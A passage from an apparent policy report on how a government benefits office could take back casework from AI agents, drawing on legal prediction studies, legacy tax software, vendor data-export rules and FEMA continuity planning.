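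Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured how much such phrases help in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*. They took 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. A language model used the judgments to write a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts. The computer had to predict whether the claimant would win, lose or get some other outcome, such as an order to submit more evidence. The researchers scored it on 1,128 claims that a human expert had labelled. They used macro-F1, which averages performance over the three outcomes with equal weight, however rare each one is. A perfect score is 100.

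| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on the ordinary text | 62.27 |
| Trained only on 200 giveaway phrases | 56.07 |
| Trained on the ordinary text, tested without the phrases | 60.85 |
| Trained again without the phrases | 61.62 |
| Legal experts with the same summaries | about 51 |

The 200 phrases were only 4% of those available to the model, yet they alone were enough for it to beat the experts. But removing them from training barely reduced the model's performance, so Watson and colleagues conclude that the judgments also contain other useful signals.

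That conclusion is probably right, though 61.62 may be too high for a true forecast. A language model picked the phrases, and on a sample of 30 it agreed with one legal reviewer 67% of the time and with the other 53%, so some phrases that give away the outcome may remain. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", could simply describe a claim about unpaid wages. The summaries were also based on judgments written after the outcome. But the summaries averaged only about 80 tokens, roughly 60 words, and a caseworker with the full file would know much more. The score is therefore a poor measure of the extent to which past decisions settle a real claim.

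The same flaw could spoil the benefits office's own tests of its files on closed claims. Even with the outcome removed, a file note such as "claimant failed to supply April payslip" could reveal it, because the agents may have written the note to explain a refusal. The office should use only papers that existed before the decision. It should also avoid published decisions, because a language model may have seen them in training.

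*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) suggests that models predict French custody rulings better when each is trained on a single judge's decisions. The study used 18,937 appeal court rulings on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both. French law lists the factors that judges may consider but doesn't rank them. Models trained on a single judge reached F1 scores of up to 92.85%, while a model trained on many judges reached 82.63% despite having 20 to 100 times more examples. The single-judge models did not work well for other judges.

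The 92.85% score is the best among several models. A language model extracted the facts from the rulings themselves, so the scores probably share the weakness that Watson and colleagues identified. The gap between the two kinds of model is better evidence than either score, because both kinds learned from facts extracted in the same way. It supports the asylum studies' conclusion that a reader needs to know whose decisions she is reading.

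### When AI agents write the decisions

If all the benefits office's agents run on one model, their decisions may resemble the record of a single judge. They could well be more consistent than those of fifty caseworkers, and so easier for a successor to learn from. But the vendor may replace the model halfway through, and ChatGPT's rationales in the humanities grants case were not very consistent.

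Consistency can also hide open questions. When human officials disagree, their conflicting decisions show the agency that a question is unsettled, and the Administrative Conference lists such conflicts among the reasons to issue a precedent. If the agents treat every second-year bonus alike, no conflict arises and nobody asks an official whether the practice is right. A successor who finds 300 refusals with the same reason may take them for settled policy, although they could all come from one choice by the model that no official reviewed.

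The reasons may also come to reflect the model's habits. Mayne and colleagues found that an unrelated model's explanations were nearly as useful for predicting a model's decisions as the model's own. A few thousand letters could therefore look like a rich body of reasoning but contain little about how that office treats doubtful claims. The habits can also remain after the model is replaced, because a new model given old decisions as examples may copy their reasoning, as may human staff who use the decisions as a guide.

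The office can reduce these risks by copying the model version and whether a person reviewed the decision from its log onto each decision. An official should also read a sample of decisions that includes grants and decide which of the agents' choices the office wants to adopt. For claim D, adopting the choice would take one sentence on whether a bonus counts after two years, and the office could then designate the decision as a precedent.

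## Cases of policy rules lost inside old government software

Governments have used computers to calculate taxes and benefits since the 1960s, and some of the rules those programs apply no longer exist in complete form anywhere else. Old software is a useful comparison for AI agents because both can keep producing decisions when the people responsible for them may not be able to say which rules they follow.

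### How a rule goes missing

Sometimes a programmer changes the code and nobody updates the written policy. The manual at the invented benefits office might say that payments are rounded down, although the payment program has rounded them to the nearest dollar since 1994. Code can also differ from the law it is meant to apply. *Catala* reports a discrepancy with OpenFisca's program for French family benefits, over a provision that lifts the income cap for families with one child in overseas territories. The discrepancy was discovered because somebody had written a second program directly from the legal text.

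A programmer can also add a special case without recording the reason. Suppose the benefits office's payment program, which is much older than its agents, contains these lines:

```
payment = base_rate
if start_year < 1988:
    payment = payment * 0.93
```

Someone whose benefit began in 1987, with a base rate of $600 a month, receives $558. The same code could have been written for either of two reasons. Perhaps people who claimed before 1988 got a lump sum in exchange for a payment 7% lower, in which case the reduction should last for life. Or perhaps Congress cut payments for one year and the programmer forgot to remove the cut afterward, in which case the office has underpaid this person by $42 a month for decades.

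Finally, the source code or the people who understood it may be gone. A computer runs a machine-readable translation of the source code, so a program can keep working after its owner has lost the version people can read. Government agencies seem to lose the people more often than the code. Walsh (2023), in *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems*, told Congress that the Social Security Administration had to rehire retired employees to maintain its programs in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. The Office of Personnel Management delayed two milestones by a year in its replacement of a financial system, partly because its staff didn't know enough about the old one.

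Rules can disappear when software is replaced, too. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) describes a telecoms system whose old code exempted some suspended accounts from a block. The exemption had been in use for fifteen years, but an automatic translation into a newer programming language dropped it without an error message.

### The Individual Master File

The Individual Master File is the US Internal Revenue Service's authoritative record of individual taxpayers' accounts, and its programs have been running since 1963. Outsiders know about the attempt to rewrite them mostly from audits, including *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Making Progress* (2020), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The file has about 961,000 lines of code. Its core programs are in assembly language, which is close to the computer's own instructions and has few recognisable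 words. Programmers can take years to become proficient in the business logic, and fewer and fewer of them know the language.

In 2014 the IRS began work on a tool to translate the assembly code automatically into Java, a modern language. The tool checked byte by byte that the new code gave the same results as the old. But in 2015 the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, found that the Java code copied the old program's structure and didn't adequately capture its business rules. An internal review a year later found the Java more complex than the original. In 2017 the IRS decided not to deploy the translated code. Programmers would instead rebuild the system from real business scenarios, such as a payment or an adjustment, and consult the translation for reference.

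The IRS still had the source code, and the old programs still worked, but it had no statement of the rules that a newcomer could understand. An exact copy of the program's behaviour didn't provide one. An agency that keeps a working copy of its AI agents could be in the same position.

The rebuild covered 146,000 lines containing most of the tax-processing logic, and the IRS aimed to finish development by September 2022. It then suspended two initiatives essential to replacing the file and moved their staff to other projects, according to Walsh. In April 2023 officials moved the target to fiscal year 2028. Difficult code was only part of the reason for the delay. TIGTA also blames a major tax law, a government shutdown and a staff shortage.

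Bogage's *IRS chief reorganizes tax agency days before filing season* reports that in January 2026 the IRS was dropping a plan to overhaul much of its old mainframe technology and would connect its existing data systems instead. More than 25,000 employees had left the agency by then. Its IT workforce had shrunk by 16% in about a year, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*. If the old code stays in use longer, fewer people will be there to explain it.

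### The French income tax program

France's tax administration, the DGFiP, calculates income tax with a program written in M, its own language, which dates from 1990. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, describe how part of the calculation came to be written outside M. The language couldn't express some calculations that involve more than one tax year, and the DGFiP no longer had the expertise to extend it. In 1995 the DGFiP added code in C, a general-purpose language, to run the M rules several times with different inputs. This code grew to 35,000 lines.

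After requests under France's freedom of information law, the DGFiP published most of the M rules. It withheld the C code because it feared someone could exploit security flaws in it, so nobody outside the agency could reproduce the full calculation. The three researchers set out to rebuild the missing parts.

They first had to find out what M does in unusual cases, such as when a taxpayer leaves a box blank. M treats a blank as "undefined" rather than zero, but adding 0 turns it into zero. In a simplified example from the paper, households with more than two children get a higher tax break and all others get the minimum. The rule tests whether "children + 0" is greater than 2. Without the "+ 0", a household that left the box blank would get an undefined result instead of the minimum. A programmer who didn't know this could easily delete the "+ 0" as pointless.

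The researchers took over a year to work out how M behaves. They made up tax returns, typed them by hand into the DGFiP's public online simulator and compared the results with their own. They understood the C part only after the DGFiP let them read its software's source code in its offices, provided they took nothing away. They also found unusual rounding rules. Before rounding a positive number down, the program adds 0.50005 instead of the usual 0.5, so 100.49996 becomes 101. Somebody may have chosen the figure to absorb tiny errors in computer arithmetic, but the formula doesn't include an explanation.

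Merigoux and colleagues then wrote a replacement called Mlang, which gave the same results as the old system on every test they had. The tests did not cover the special rules for correcting someone's tax after an audit, because the DGFiP had not shared those cases. The DGFiP approved Mlang as a replacement. The *Mlang* page on data.code.gouv.fr, a government index of public code, now lists it under the administration's own account, but doesn't show how much of the old system Mlang has replaced.

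The DGFiP had its source code all along, so these rules were hidden from the researchers but not lost to the state. The case still shows how hard it is to infer rules without all the source code. Three specialists in programming languages had the published rules and a working simulator, but they still had to read the remaining source code to finish.

### Systems that are hard to change

In spring 2020, when unemployment claims in the United States reached record levels, New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL. Congress had just added a temporary supplement to unemployment benefits, choosing a flat $600 a week partly because many states' systems couldn't quickly be changed to pay a percentage of each person's former wages. These problems are weak evidence that policy rules had been lost, because the states kept calculating ordinary benefits and the number of claims would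 have strained newer systems too.

The same caution applies to GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). GAO asked 24 agencies for the three old systems they most needed to modernise, scored the resulting 69 and selected the 11 with the highest scores. Those 11 are between 23 and 60 years old:

| Finding | Systems, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Outdated programming language | 8 |
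| Known security vulnerabilities | 7 |
| Unsupported hardware or software | 4 |
| Complete modernisation plan | 3 |
| Incomplete plan | 6 |
| No plan | 2 |

These findings don't prove that any agency has lost a rule. A COBOL program can be well documented, and an agency may understand a system it has no plan to replace. The scoring attributes that GAO names, such as age, cost and vendor support, don't include whether the rules exist in writing. GAO also withheld the systems' names for security reasons, so outsiders can't check. Only three plans fully covered what would happen to the old system, which is the finding most relevant to lost rules. If an agency switches off a program that contains the only complete version of a rule, it may lose the rule. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring plans for such systems, but by February 2026 Congress had not acted.

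These cases are better evidence of how rules go missing, and what it takes to recover them, than of how often this happens in government software generally. GAO's 2019 list is of the worst systems, and other case histories are similarly biased towards failures. By February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three of the ten systems on GAO's list. Those projects may have lost no rules, or they may have lost some without anyone noticing yet.

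### Recovering a rule step by step

Staff at the benefits office could recover the rule in the payment program as follows:

1. Trace the output back to its inputs. Starting from the payment amount, they find every line that changes it, including lines in programs that run before or after the main one. Anyone who read only the M rules in France would have missed the C code.
2. Isolate the conditions. They change one fact at a time and run the program again. If a claim that began in 1987 pays $558 and the same claim with a start year of 1988 pays $600, the year matters.
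3. State each condition as a rule, with the file and line it came from: "If the benefit began before 1988, pay 93% of the base rate."
4. Test the written rules against past cases. A colleague who hasn't seen the code works out 1,000 old payments from the rules alone. Suppose 970 match what the office paid, and the other 30 all went to people who had moved from one benefit to another. The program must contain a further rule for them, so staff trace those payments too.
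5. Ask policy staff which results they intended. They may find a circular from 1987 about lump sums. If they find nothing, an official has to decide whether to keep the reduction, and should record why.

The fifth step is necessary because past payments may be wrong. If the reduction was a temporary cut that someone forgot to end, a rule that matched all 1,000 payments would continue the underpayment.

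Past cases also cover only situations that somebody thought of or that came up. The DGFiP's lawyers write its test cases by hand, and Merigoux and colleagues could use 476 of them. They then had a program generate about 30,000 valid tax returns and reduced these to 275 that behaved differently from one another. The 275 returns reached parts of the calculation that the lawyers' cases had not. The benefits office could generate unusual claims in the same way, though only policy staff could say whether the resulting payments were right.

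### AI tools that read old code

Programmers already use AI to explain old code and write manuals for it. Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* describes a team that used such tools on a European government agency's pension system. It also cites a McKinsey estimate that in three years AI has cut the cost of modernising a large financial institution's transaction system by well over half. McKinsey sells a tool of this kind, and neither account includes a measure of how many rules the AI got right.

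Ahmed and Galib measured how well a language model could recover rules from code. They wrote eight small programs in the style of old telecoms and banking systems, containing 106 business rules. Of these, 64 were explicit in the code and 42 had to be inferred from things like default values and error handling. GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, found on average 92.3% of the rules in each program, and 90.2% of the rules it listed were on the researchers' own list. In the program with the worst result, it missed 3 of 13 rules, all three of them time limits inside nested conditions.

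This is encouraging, but the real figure is probably lower. GPT-4o had drafted the researchers' list from the same code before one of them edited it, so a rule that language models tend to overlook could be missing from both lists. The longest program also had only 310 lines, and the Individual Master File is about 3,000 times as long. Invented code may be easier to read, too. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) had AI write COBOL programs and then deliberately degrade them, but experts with decades of experience still found the results too artificial to capture the variety of defects in real old code.

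The AI did much worse at rebuilding the programs from its rules, and the new versions passed only 23% of tests on average. In a program for billing disputes, an automatic correction step fixed two rules but broke seven others. A newer model, GPT-5.3-codex, scored only 7.8% with the same method. Some of the new programs didn't run at all, so misunderstood rules don't fully explain the low scores. The AI did better at listing the rules, which matters more for a hand-back than new code does.

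Someone still has to check the list. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) warns that a model can write a fluent summary that completely misinterprets the business logic, and that old COBOL systems often have no documents to compare it with. The paper proposes combining several automatic measures to pick out the summaries that need expert review. Models also have little COBOL to learn from. *CoSTAR* (2026) reports that COBOL makes up 0.0186% of programming-language tokens, the units of text that models process, because owners keep much of their code confidential. The same paper notes that human reviewers can miss a substantial share of the bugs in AI-written code. Testing the rules against past payments is therefore a safer check than having an expert read them.

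A more basic objection is that code shows what a system does but not why. If the office asked a model to document the factor of 0.93, it might write "transitional adjustment for claims before 1988", which sounds like a reason but only restates the code and adds a guess. The objection is correct, and even a better model can't recover a reason from code that doesn't contain it. Staff or an AI tool might still find the reason in old statutes, budget papers or requests for changes to the program. Staff can pay next month's benefits correctly by the old rule without knowing why it exists. They need the reason when a claimant appeals or the law changes, because they then have to decide whether the reduction should continue.

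### Old code compared with model weights

People can read old code line by line, which is a great advantage over a model's weights. A programmer who knows nothing about the benefits office will reach the line with 0.93 if she reads far enough, and she can see from it exactly which claims it affects. If an AI agent had picked up the same habit, no such line would exist, and staff would find the habit only if they thought to rerun claims with different start years.

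The French researchers also began by experimenting on a system they couldn't see inside, but M always gave the same answer to the same tax return, which a model may not do. When experiments were not enough, they could read the source code, whereas the benefits office would have none to read for a practice that came from the model's weights.

Somebody typed 0.93 into the payment program, presumably on instructions, so an old file may still explain it. The model's practice, however, may never have had an official reason. Staff could search the archives for years without finding one, and would do better to ask an official to decide what the rule should be.

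## Cases of government data held by vendors or in obsolete formats

Staff who want to trace a rule through old records need those records on a computer they control. The invented benefits office runs its AI agents on a vendor's platform, which holds much of what the agents wrote. After a hand-back, staff can work with that material only if the office gets it off the platform in a usable form.

### What an export has to contain

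Exported data is usable only if six things survive: the files, a format that current software can open, the structure (which field holds what), the meaning of any codes, the links between records, and the history of changes.

Suppose the vendor's service ends on 22 June 2026. The vendor exports every claim as a line in a text file, along with a folder of documents. This is the line for claim 20417, which the agents refused in May because of a Christmas bonus:

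```
claim_id,status,reason,income_1,income_2,updated,documents
20417,4,17,1950,100,2026-06-20,88213;88214;90177
```

The vendor has left nothing out of this line, and any computer can open the file. A caseworker can guess that the claimant earns $1,950 a month, and perhaps that the 100 is the monthly share of the claimant's bonus. But the caseworker doesn't know that reason 17 means "repeated bonus counted as regular income" or that status 4 means "refused, review due".

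Document 90177 is a letter from the employer confirming that the bonus will stop, so the office must now reconsider the claim, as it promised. The export software renamed the documents in sequence, starting with file_000001.pdf, so the caseworker would have to open thousands of files to find the letter. The line also shows only the latest status, so the caseworker can't tell from it that the status changed from 3 to 4 when the letter arrived.

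Three more files would make the export usable: a list of codes, a list matching document numbers to file names, and a dated list of changes. The vendor can produce them easily while its database is running, but perhaps not afterwards.

### What agents leave on a vendor's platform

Some platforms store an agent's conversations and give the customer's software only an identifier for each one. An office that saved only these identifiers would have no copy of the text. OpenAI's Assistants interface stored conversations this way. In August 2025 the company announced that it would shut the interface down a year later, and its migration guide offered no automatic tool for moving old conversations to the replacement.

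Google launched a platform for government AI agents in October 2026 that can process payslips and other documents people send in. MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026) reports Google's claims that agency data, prompts and outputs stay within the agency's part of the cloud and that the platform has built-in audit logs. This protects the data from outsiders, but it doesn't guarantee that another system could use it. The platform also includes prebuilt "skills", or instructions for particular tasks. If the benefits office's agents used one to read payslips, part of the office's procedure would be in Google's text and not in its own standing instructions.

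An agent's notes are easier to move because they are text, but they may refer to things that exist only on the old platform. A note such as "for second jobs, use tool 14" doesn't help a caseworker who has no list of the tools.

A search index built from embeddings works only with the model that computed them. Another model represents the same passage with different numbers, so its queries can't be compared with the old index. An office that changes models therefore has to rebuild the index from the source text. For 50,000 passages of 500 words, or about 33 million tokens, this would cost around $3 at an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens. If the office received the index but lost the policy documents, it couldn't rebuild the index, and staff couldn't read the policies from the numbers in the old one.

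### US rules on getting data back

The main federal rules on buying AI are in OMB's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and to older contracts renewed after that date. Where applicable, contracts must include terms that reduce vendor lock-in, which occurs when leaving a vendor becomes too expensive. The memo's examples are transfer of the vendor's knowledge, portable data and models, rights to code and models produced under the contract, and clear pricing.

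Once an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should agree with the vendor on the format and usability of the data, when access will end, and how to transfer everything. These are the right subjects for the office to raise about claim 20417, but the agency can enforce only what it put in the contract. M-25-22 also exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as an ordinary word processor with an AI feature.

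The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, has added a more specific clause to its own purchases of language models. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers agentic systems, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that contractors must support the export of "Government Data" in open or standard machine-readable formats and must not materially impair a move to another service. They must normally give 30 days' notice before replacing a model.

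However, the clause's definition of the government's data leaves out metadata and logs from what the model produces, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Depending on how a vendor reads "metadata", the exclusion could cover the dates of changes and the links between documents, which the export of claim 20417 lacked. The table applies the clause to the office's material, though no court or agency seems to have interpreted the clause yet.

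| Material on the platform | Must the vendor support export? | When the contract ends |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' papers and prompts | Yes | Vendor deletes its copy |
| Decisions and agents' notes | Probably, as model outputs | Vendor deletes its copy |
| Event log | Probably not | Depends on the contract |
| Search index | Unclear | Vendor deletes it |
| Model tuned on the office's claims | Depends on the contract | Vendor deletes the tuned weights |
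| Vendor's prebuilt skills | Probably not | Vendor keeps them |

The vendor must permanently delete this material unless the government's contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects claimants' privacy, but the office then can't ask for a second export if the first is unusable. Before it lets the vendor delete anything, the office should have a few caseworkers try to continue some open claims from the export. To get the logs, the office may have to rely on the older regulation that gives the government the records of contractors who perform its functions.

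### Archive formats and the EU Data Act

The US National Archives lists preferred and acceptable file formats for the permanent records agencies transfer to it. For databases, its regulations also require the record layout, a definition of each data element and tables that translate the codes. With those tables, the caseworker would have known what status 4 meant. But agencies usually destroy benefit files after some years, so the transfer rules wouldn't normally apply to them. Another regulation requires agencies to plan for moving electronic records to a new system if they need them for longer than the original will last. The benefits office could copy the database documentation requirements into its contract with the vendor.

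Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services the right to switch to another provider or move their work back to their own computers. As adopted in 2023, the Act lets contracts require at most two months' notice. The move must normally be complete within 30 days, or within seven months if the provider shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve data. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, but this ban doesn't cover services built mostly for one customer, which might include a benefits agent.

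The Data Act's definition of exportable data includes metadata generated by the customer's use of the service, but excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. An EU office would therefore have a better claim to its agents' logs than a US office has under GSA's clause, unless the vendor could show that the logs revealed how its product worked.

### Buying AI on commercial terms

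Under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government buys commercial products largely on the terms other customers get. The Center for Progressive Reform's *FAR from the APA* argues that such purchases conflict with the duty to give reasons, because quick commercial deals are often made without a robust check of how the product works. Its main example is SweetREX, a tool that DOGE used to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations. SweetREX ran mainly on Google's Gemini, so the government was unlikely to fully understand how the model had been trained. If the model relied on a factor that Congress did not intend, the agency would have unknowingly relied on it too.

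The argument is sound for the model, and GSA's clause does little to change that, since vendors keep their base models. It is weaker for the data around the model. The clause overrides a vendor's conflicting commercial agreements, which shows that the government can demand more than ordinary customers get. But it covers only GSA purchases, so an agency that buys elsewhere has to negotiate its own terms.

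Vendors objected to GSA's draft clause partly because it required more of them than other customers do. CGP's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), from an association of government suppliers, argued that the draft departed from common commercial practice and would work against the administration's aim of adopting commercial AI. The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked GSA to narrow the provisions on data and intellectual property ownership, and called some duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. In practice, a company that builds agents on another developer's model also can't export anything that developer doesn't provide.

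Under the final clause, vendors still own their existing workflows, documentation, knowledge base articles and know-how, even if they improve them during the contract. That is fair for material they sell to many customers, but it is a poor reason to withhold a list of status codes or the dates a single claim changed, since neither would help a competitor build the product. The office can avoid most of these disputes by writing its own procedures and keeping the master copy.

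### Format loss and vendor exits

The BBC's Domesday Project is the best-known case of format obsolescence. In 1986 the BBC published a survey of British life to mark 900 years since the original Domesday Book. It cost about £2.5 million and was stored on laser discs that needed a special player and a BBC microcomputer. The data survived on the discs, but by 2002 few players still worked. That year researchers at Leeds and Michigan universities demonstrated software that imitated the old computer on a modern one. The BBC put one disc's contents online in 2011.

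Such stories can be exaggerated. Adams and Brown, writing in the National Archives' magazine *Prologue* in 2000, reported that by 1979 the Census Bureau had copied all but two of 642 tapes from the 1960 census to a newer format. Many people had believed that the US lost the census data because the tapes were obsolete.

An agency that changes software vendors can lose the use of its past analysis. BuzzFeed News reported in 2017 that the New York Police Department was replacing Palantir's analysis software and had asked for the analysis it had produced with that software. Palantir supplied a file but, according to the report, not a way to translate it for the new system, because that would have exposed its intellectual property. The department still had its raw data, such as arrest records. The benefits office could similarly keep every payslip but lose the agents' findings about what each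 one showed.

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein had an easier exit when it moved its email from Microsoft's software to open-source programs. The move took six months, ended in October 2025 and covered more than 40,000 mailboxes with over 100 million emails and calendar entries. The state's digital ministry expected its wider move away from Microsoft to cost about €9 million in 2026 and save over €15 million a year in licences. These are the ministry's own figures, and staff complained of problems during the change. Email is also a favourable case, because many programs can read its formats and the people who wrote the messages still work there.

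### The 2026 federal AI deals

In 2025 GSA negotiated very low prices for access to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, starting at $0.47 per agency. All three deals were to end on 30 September 2026. In August a GSA official said prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*.

Every deal was extended or replaced. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that agencies now pay for ChatGPT based on usage, at half price. Anthropic extended its Claude deal by one month (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*), then reached a new agreement with a 40% discount (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google extended its Gemini deal twice (for the second extension, see Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

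| Model | What followed 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | New deal from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 |
| Claude | Extension to 31 October, then a new usage-based deal |
| Gemini | Extension to 15 November, then to 28 February 2027 |

So the end date did not force agencies to move their data, and it did not test whether they could. Some agencies may have left because of the new prices, but GSA and the vendors seem to have published nothing about what happened to stored conversations. The ChatGPT deal is subject to GSA's AI terms and conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access* (2026). If these include the new clause, agencies using ChatGPT have a right to export their data.

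FedScoop's *Google extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* shows that Google's first extension appeared on GSA's website one day before the deal would have ended. GSA may have told agencies earlier in private, but an office with 6,000 open claims that relied on the website would have had one day to export them.

In February 2026 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to lift limits on military uses of Claude, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). In August a federal court struck down a related government action as unlawful retaliation, though an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that its government product now has about eight times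 as many weekly users as in February, although the order may have lowered the February figure.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to the invented office's situation, because agencies had to stop using an AI system for reasons unrelated to how well it worked. Agencies that complied could have recorded how long their exports took and what was missing from them, but none appears to have published such an account.

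## Continuity plans, transition files and cases of people taking over work

An agency that has recovered its data from a vendor still needs people who can carry on the work. Governments already plan for two situations in which work changes hands. Continuity plans cover emergencies such as a fire or a cyberattack, when staff must work from another site or colleagues elsewhere must take over. Transition files prepare an agency for new political leaders after an election. The invented benefits office could borrow from both, although governments designed neither for a hand-back.

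### US continuity plans

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) writes the continuity rules for US federal agencies. Its main directive, *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024), requires each agency to identify its essential functions, meaning those it cannot put off even in an emergency. The agency must be able to perform them within 12 hours of activating its plan and continue for at least 30 days or until normal operations resume.

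A companion directive, FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Essential Functions Risk Identification and Management* (2024), directs agencies to set a maximum tolerable downtime for each essential function, which is the longest it can stop before the damage to the agency's mission becomes unacceptable. Paying existing claimants would probably count as essential, because they need the money for rent. The office might decide that new claims can wait, in which case it could plan for them in less detail. In 2004 GAO found that some agencies had listed functions of secondary importance as essential and left out programmes that OMB considered high-impact.

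The official responsible for each essential function records the leaders, staff, systems, data and sites the function needs. The staff entry lists how many people are needed and with what skills. FEMA's example is four licensed civil engineers with experience inspecting roads and bridges, who must be at the alternate site within eight hours.

If the usual staff can't work, an agency can use what FEMA calls devolution to transfer its legal authority and responsibility to other staff, usually at a distant site. The agency must keep a roster of trained people for this, including backups, train them every year, and have them test their equipment. It should also "consider" giving them job aids, standard operating procedures, desk guides and handbooks. The benefits office would need all of this for a hand-back, including the job aids and other written materials that aren't mandatory.

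Agencies must also put delegations of authority in writing, so that everyone knows which officials may make which decisions and when. These delegations are easy to overlook in a hand-back, and a new caseworker who knows how to decide a claim may still lack the authority to refuse it.

Once the emergency is over, the agency returns to normal operations, a process called reconstitution. This includes assessing the state of the records, repairing damaged ones, and hiring and training replacement staff. The directive allows for newcomers but doesn't explain how they are to learn the job.

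Agencies must hold an exercise at least every two years for each essential function, and every year for functions that support national ones such as defence. Afterwards they write a report on what went wrong, which they must make available to FEMA but not to the public. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of whether the substitutes could do the work.

### Records for people who have never seen them

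Essential records are those an agency needs to operate in an emergency, or to protect the legal and financial rights of the government and the people its work affects. The regulation that covers them, 36 CFR part 1223 (eCFR, *Managing Vital Records*, 2009), still uses the older term "vital records" and refers to a 2008 FEMA directive that FEMA has since replaced. The regulation's examples include social security, retirement and insurance records, so the benefits office's claim files would very likely qualify.

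The regulation requires easy-to-follow procedures for retrieving these records, because people unfamiliar with the records may have to use them. For electronic systems, the agency must also have suitable hardware and software and enough documentation to operate them. This is more practical than the general rules on federal records, which only require agencies to keep successors in mind. An office that took the requirement seriously would probably keep the list of status codes that was missing from the vendor's export of claim 20417.

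FEMA also requires agencies to keep an essential records packet at their alternate sites. It contains an inventory of the records with their precise locations, instructions for getting keys or other access, a list of the equipment and software needed, and contacts for record recovery experts and vendors. When agencies assess the risks to their records each year, they must address "the capture and protection of work-in-progress essential information". This could cover the 6,000 open claims, including what the agents had asked for and promised.

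Older material has less protection. Under the regulation, "only the most recent and complete sources of the information are vital records". An agency may destroy an emergency copy once it is out of date, though the original stays subject to the normal retention rules. This approach makes sense for recovering from a flood, when staff need current procedures, but an appeal about a claim from two years ago depends on the instructions that applied then.

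The table compares these rules with the six things that the benefits office's new staff need.

| Need | What the continuity rules provide | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in force | Protected copies of current policies and procedures | Superseded versions |
| State of open cases | Protection for essential work in progress | Agents' notes, if the office didn't list them as essential |
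| Reasons for past decisions | Protection for claim files | Any reason the agents never wrote down |
| Working procedures | Desk guides, as a recommendation | Steps for doing the work without agents |
| Usable data | Software, system documentation and access instructions | Data that only the vendor can read |
| Know-how | Trained substitutes | Anyone who has decided claims by hand |

### Where AI agents fit into a continuity plan

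Neither FEMA's main directive nor part 1223 mentions AI. A planner would probably list the benefits agents under "equipment and systems", next to the payment software, which would have awkward consequences.

The staff entry in a continuity plan describes the people who perform the function now. If six supervisors oversee the AI agents, the plan may list only six people as the staff needed, even though the office will need fifty caseworkers when the agents stop.

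The plan may also treat a second copy of the agents as the solution. FEMA requires alternate sites to have the systems and configurations that staff use every day. A second copy would help if the office's building burned down, but not if the vendor withdrew the model or the government ordered agencies to stop using it. FEMA warns against the similar mistake of treating a plan for restoring computer systems as a substitute for a continuity plan.

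The existing rules would allow a better plan. The directive lists "staff unavailability" among the events that can activate a continuity plan, and an office could treat the loss of its AI agents the same way. It would then have to name the people who take over, train them and rehearse with them. It could also treat the vendor as an external dependency, which means asking whether the vendor has its own continuity plan. Agencies must write continuity requirements into contracts so that essential functions can continue for at least 30 days. The office could use those requirements to keep access to its data while staff take over.

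FEMA may still change the directives. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) describes an executive order that calls for a review of all infrastructure, continuity and preparedness policies. The stated aims are to modernise and simplify those policies. The summary doesn't mention AI.

### Handover files for a new administration

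The Presidential Transition Act of 1963, as amended, requires agencies to prepare for a change of president. In an election year, each agency appoints a senior career official to lead its preparations. The agency must have succession plans for its senior political posts by 15 September and finish its briefing materials for the incoming team by 1 November.

A typical briefing book describes the agency's mission, organisation, budget and staff, and lists the decisions, lawsuits and deadlines that will come up in the first few months. The invented office's entry might read: "AI agents decide our claims. The vendor's contract ends in June, 6,000 claims are open, and a claimant is suing us over how we count bonuses." A new agency head would learn from this that she must soon decide whether to renew the contract, but a caseworker couldn't use it to decide claims.

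That is reasonable for a change of president, because the career staff keep doing the casework. The briefing book doesn't need to explain how to count a bonus when the new agency head can ask someone who does it every day. In a hand-back, the agents were doing the casework, so there may be nobody to ask.

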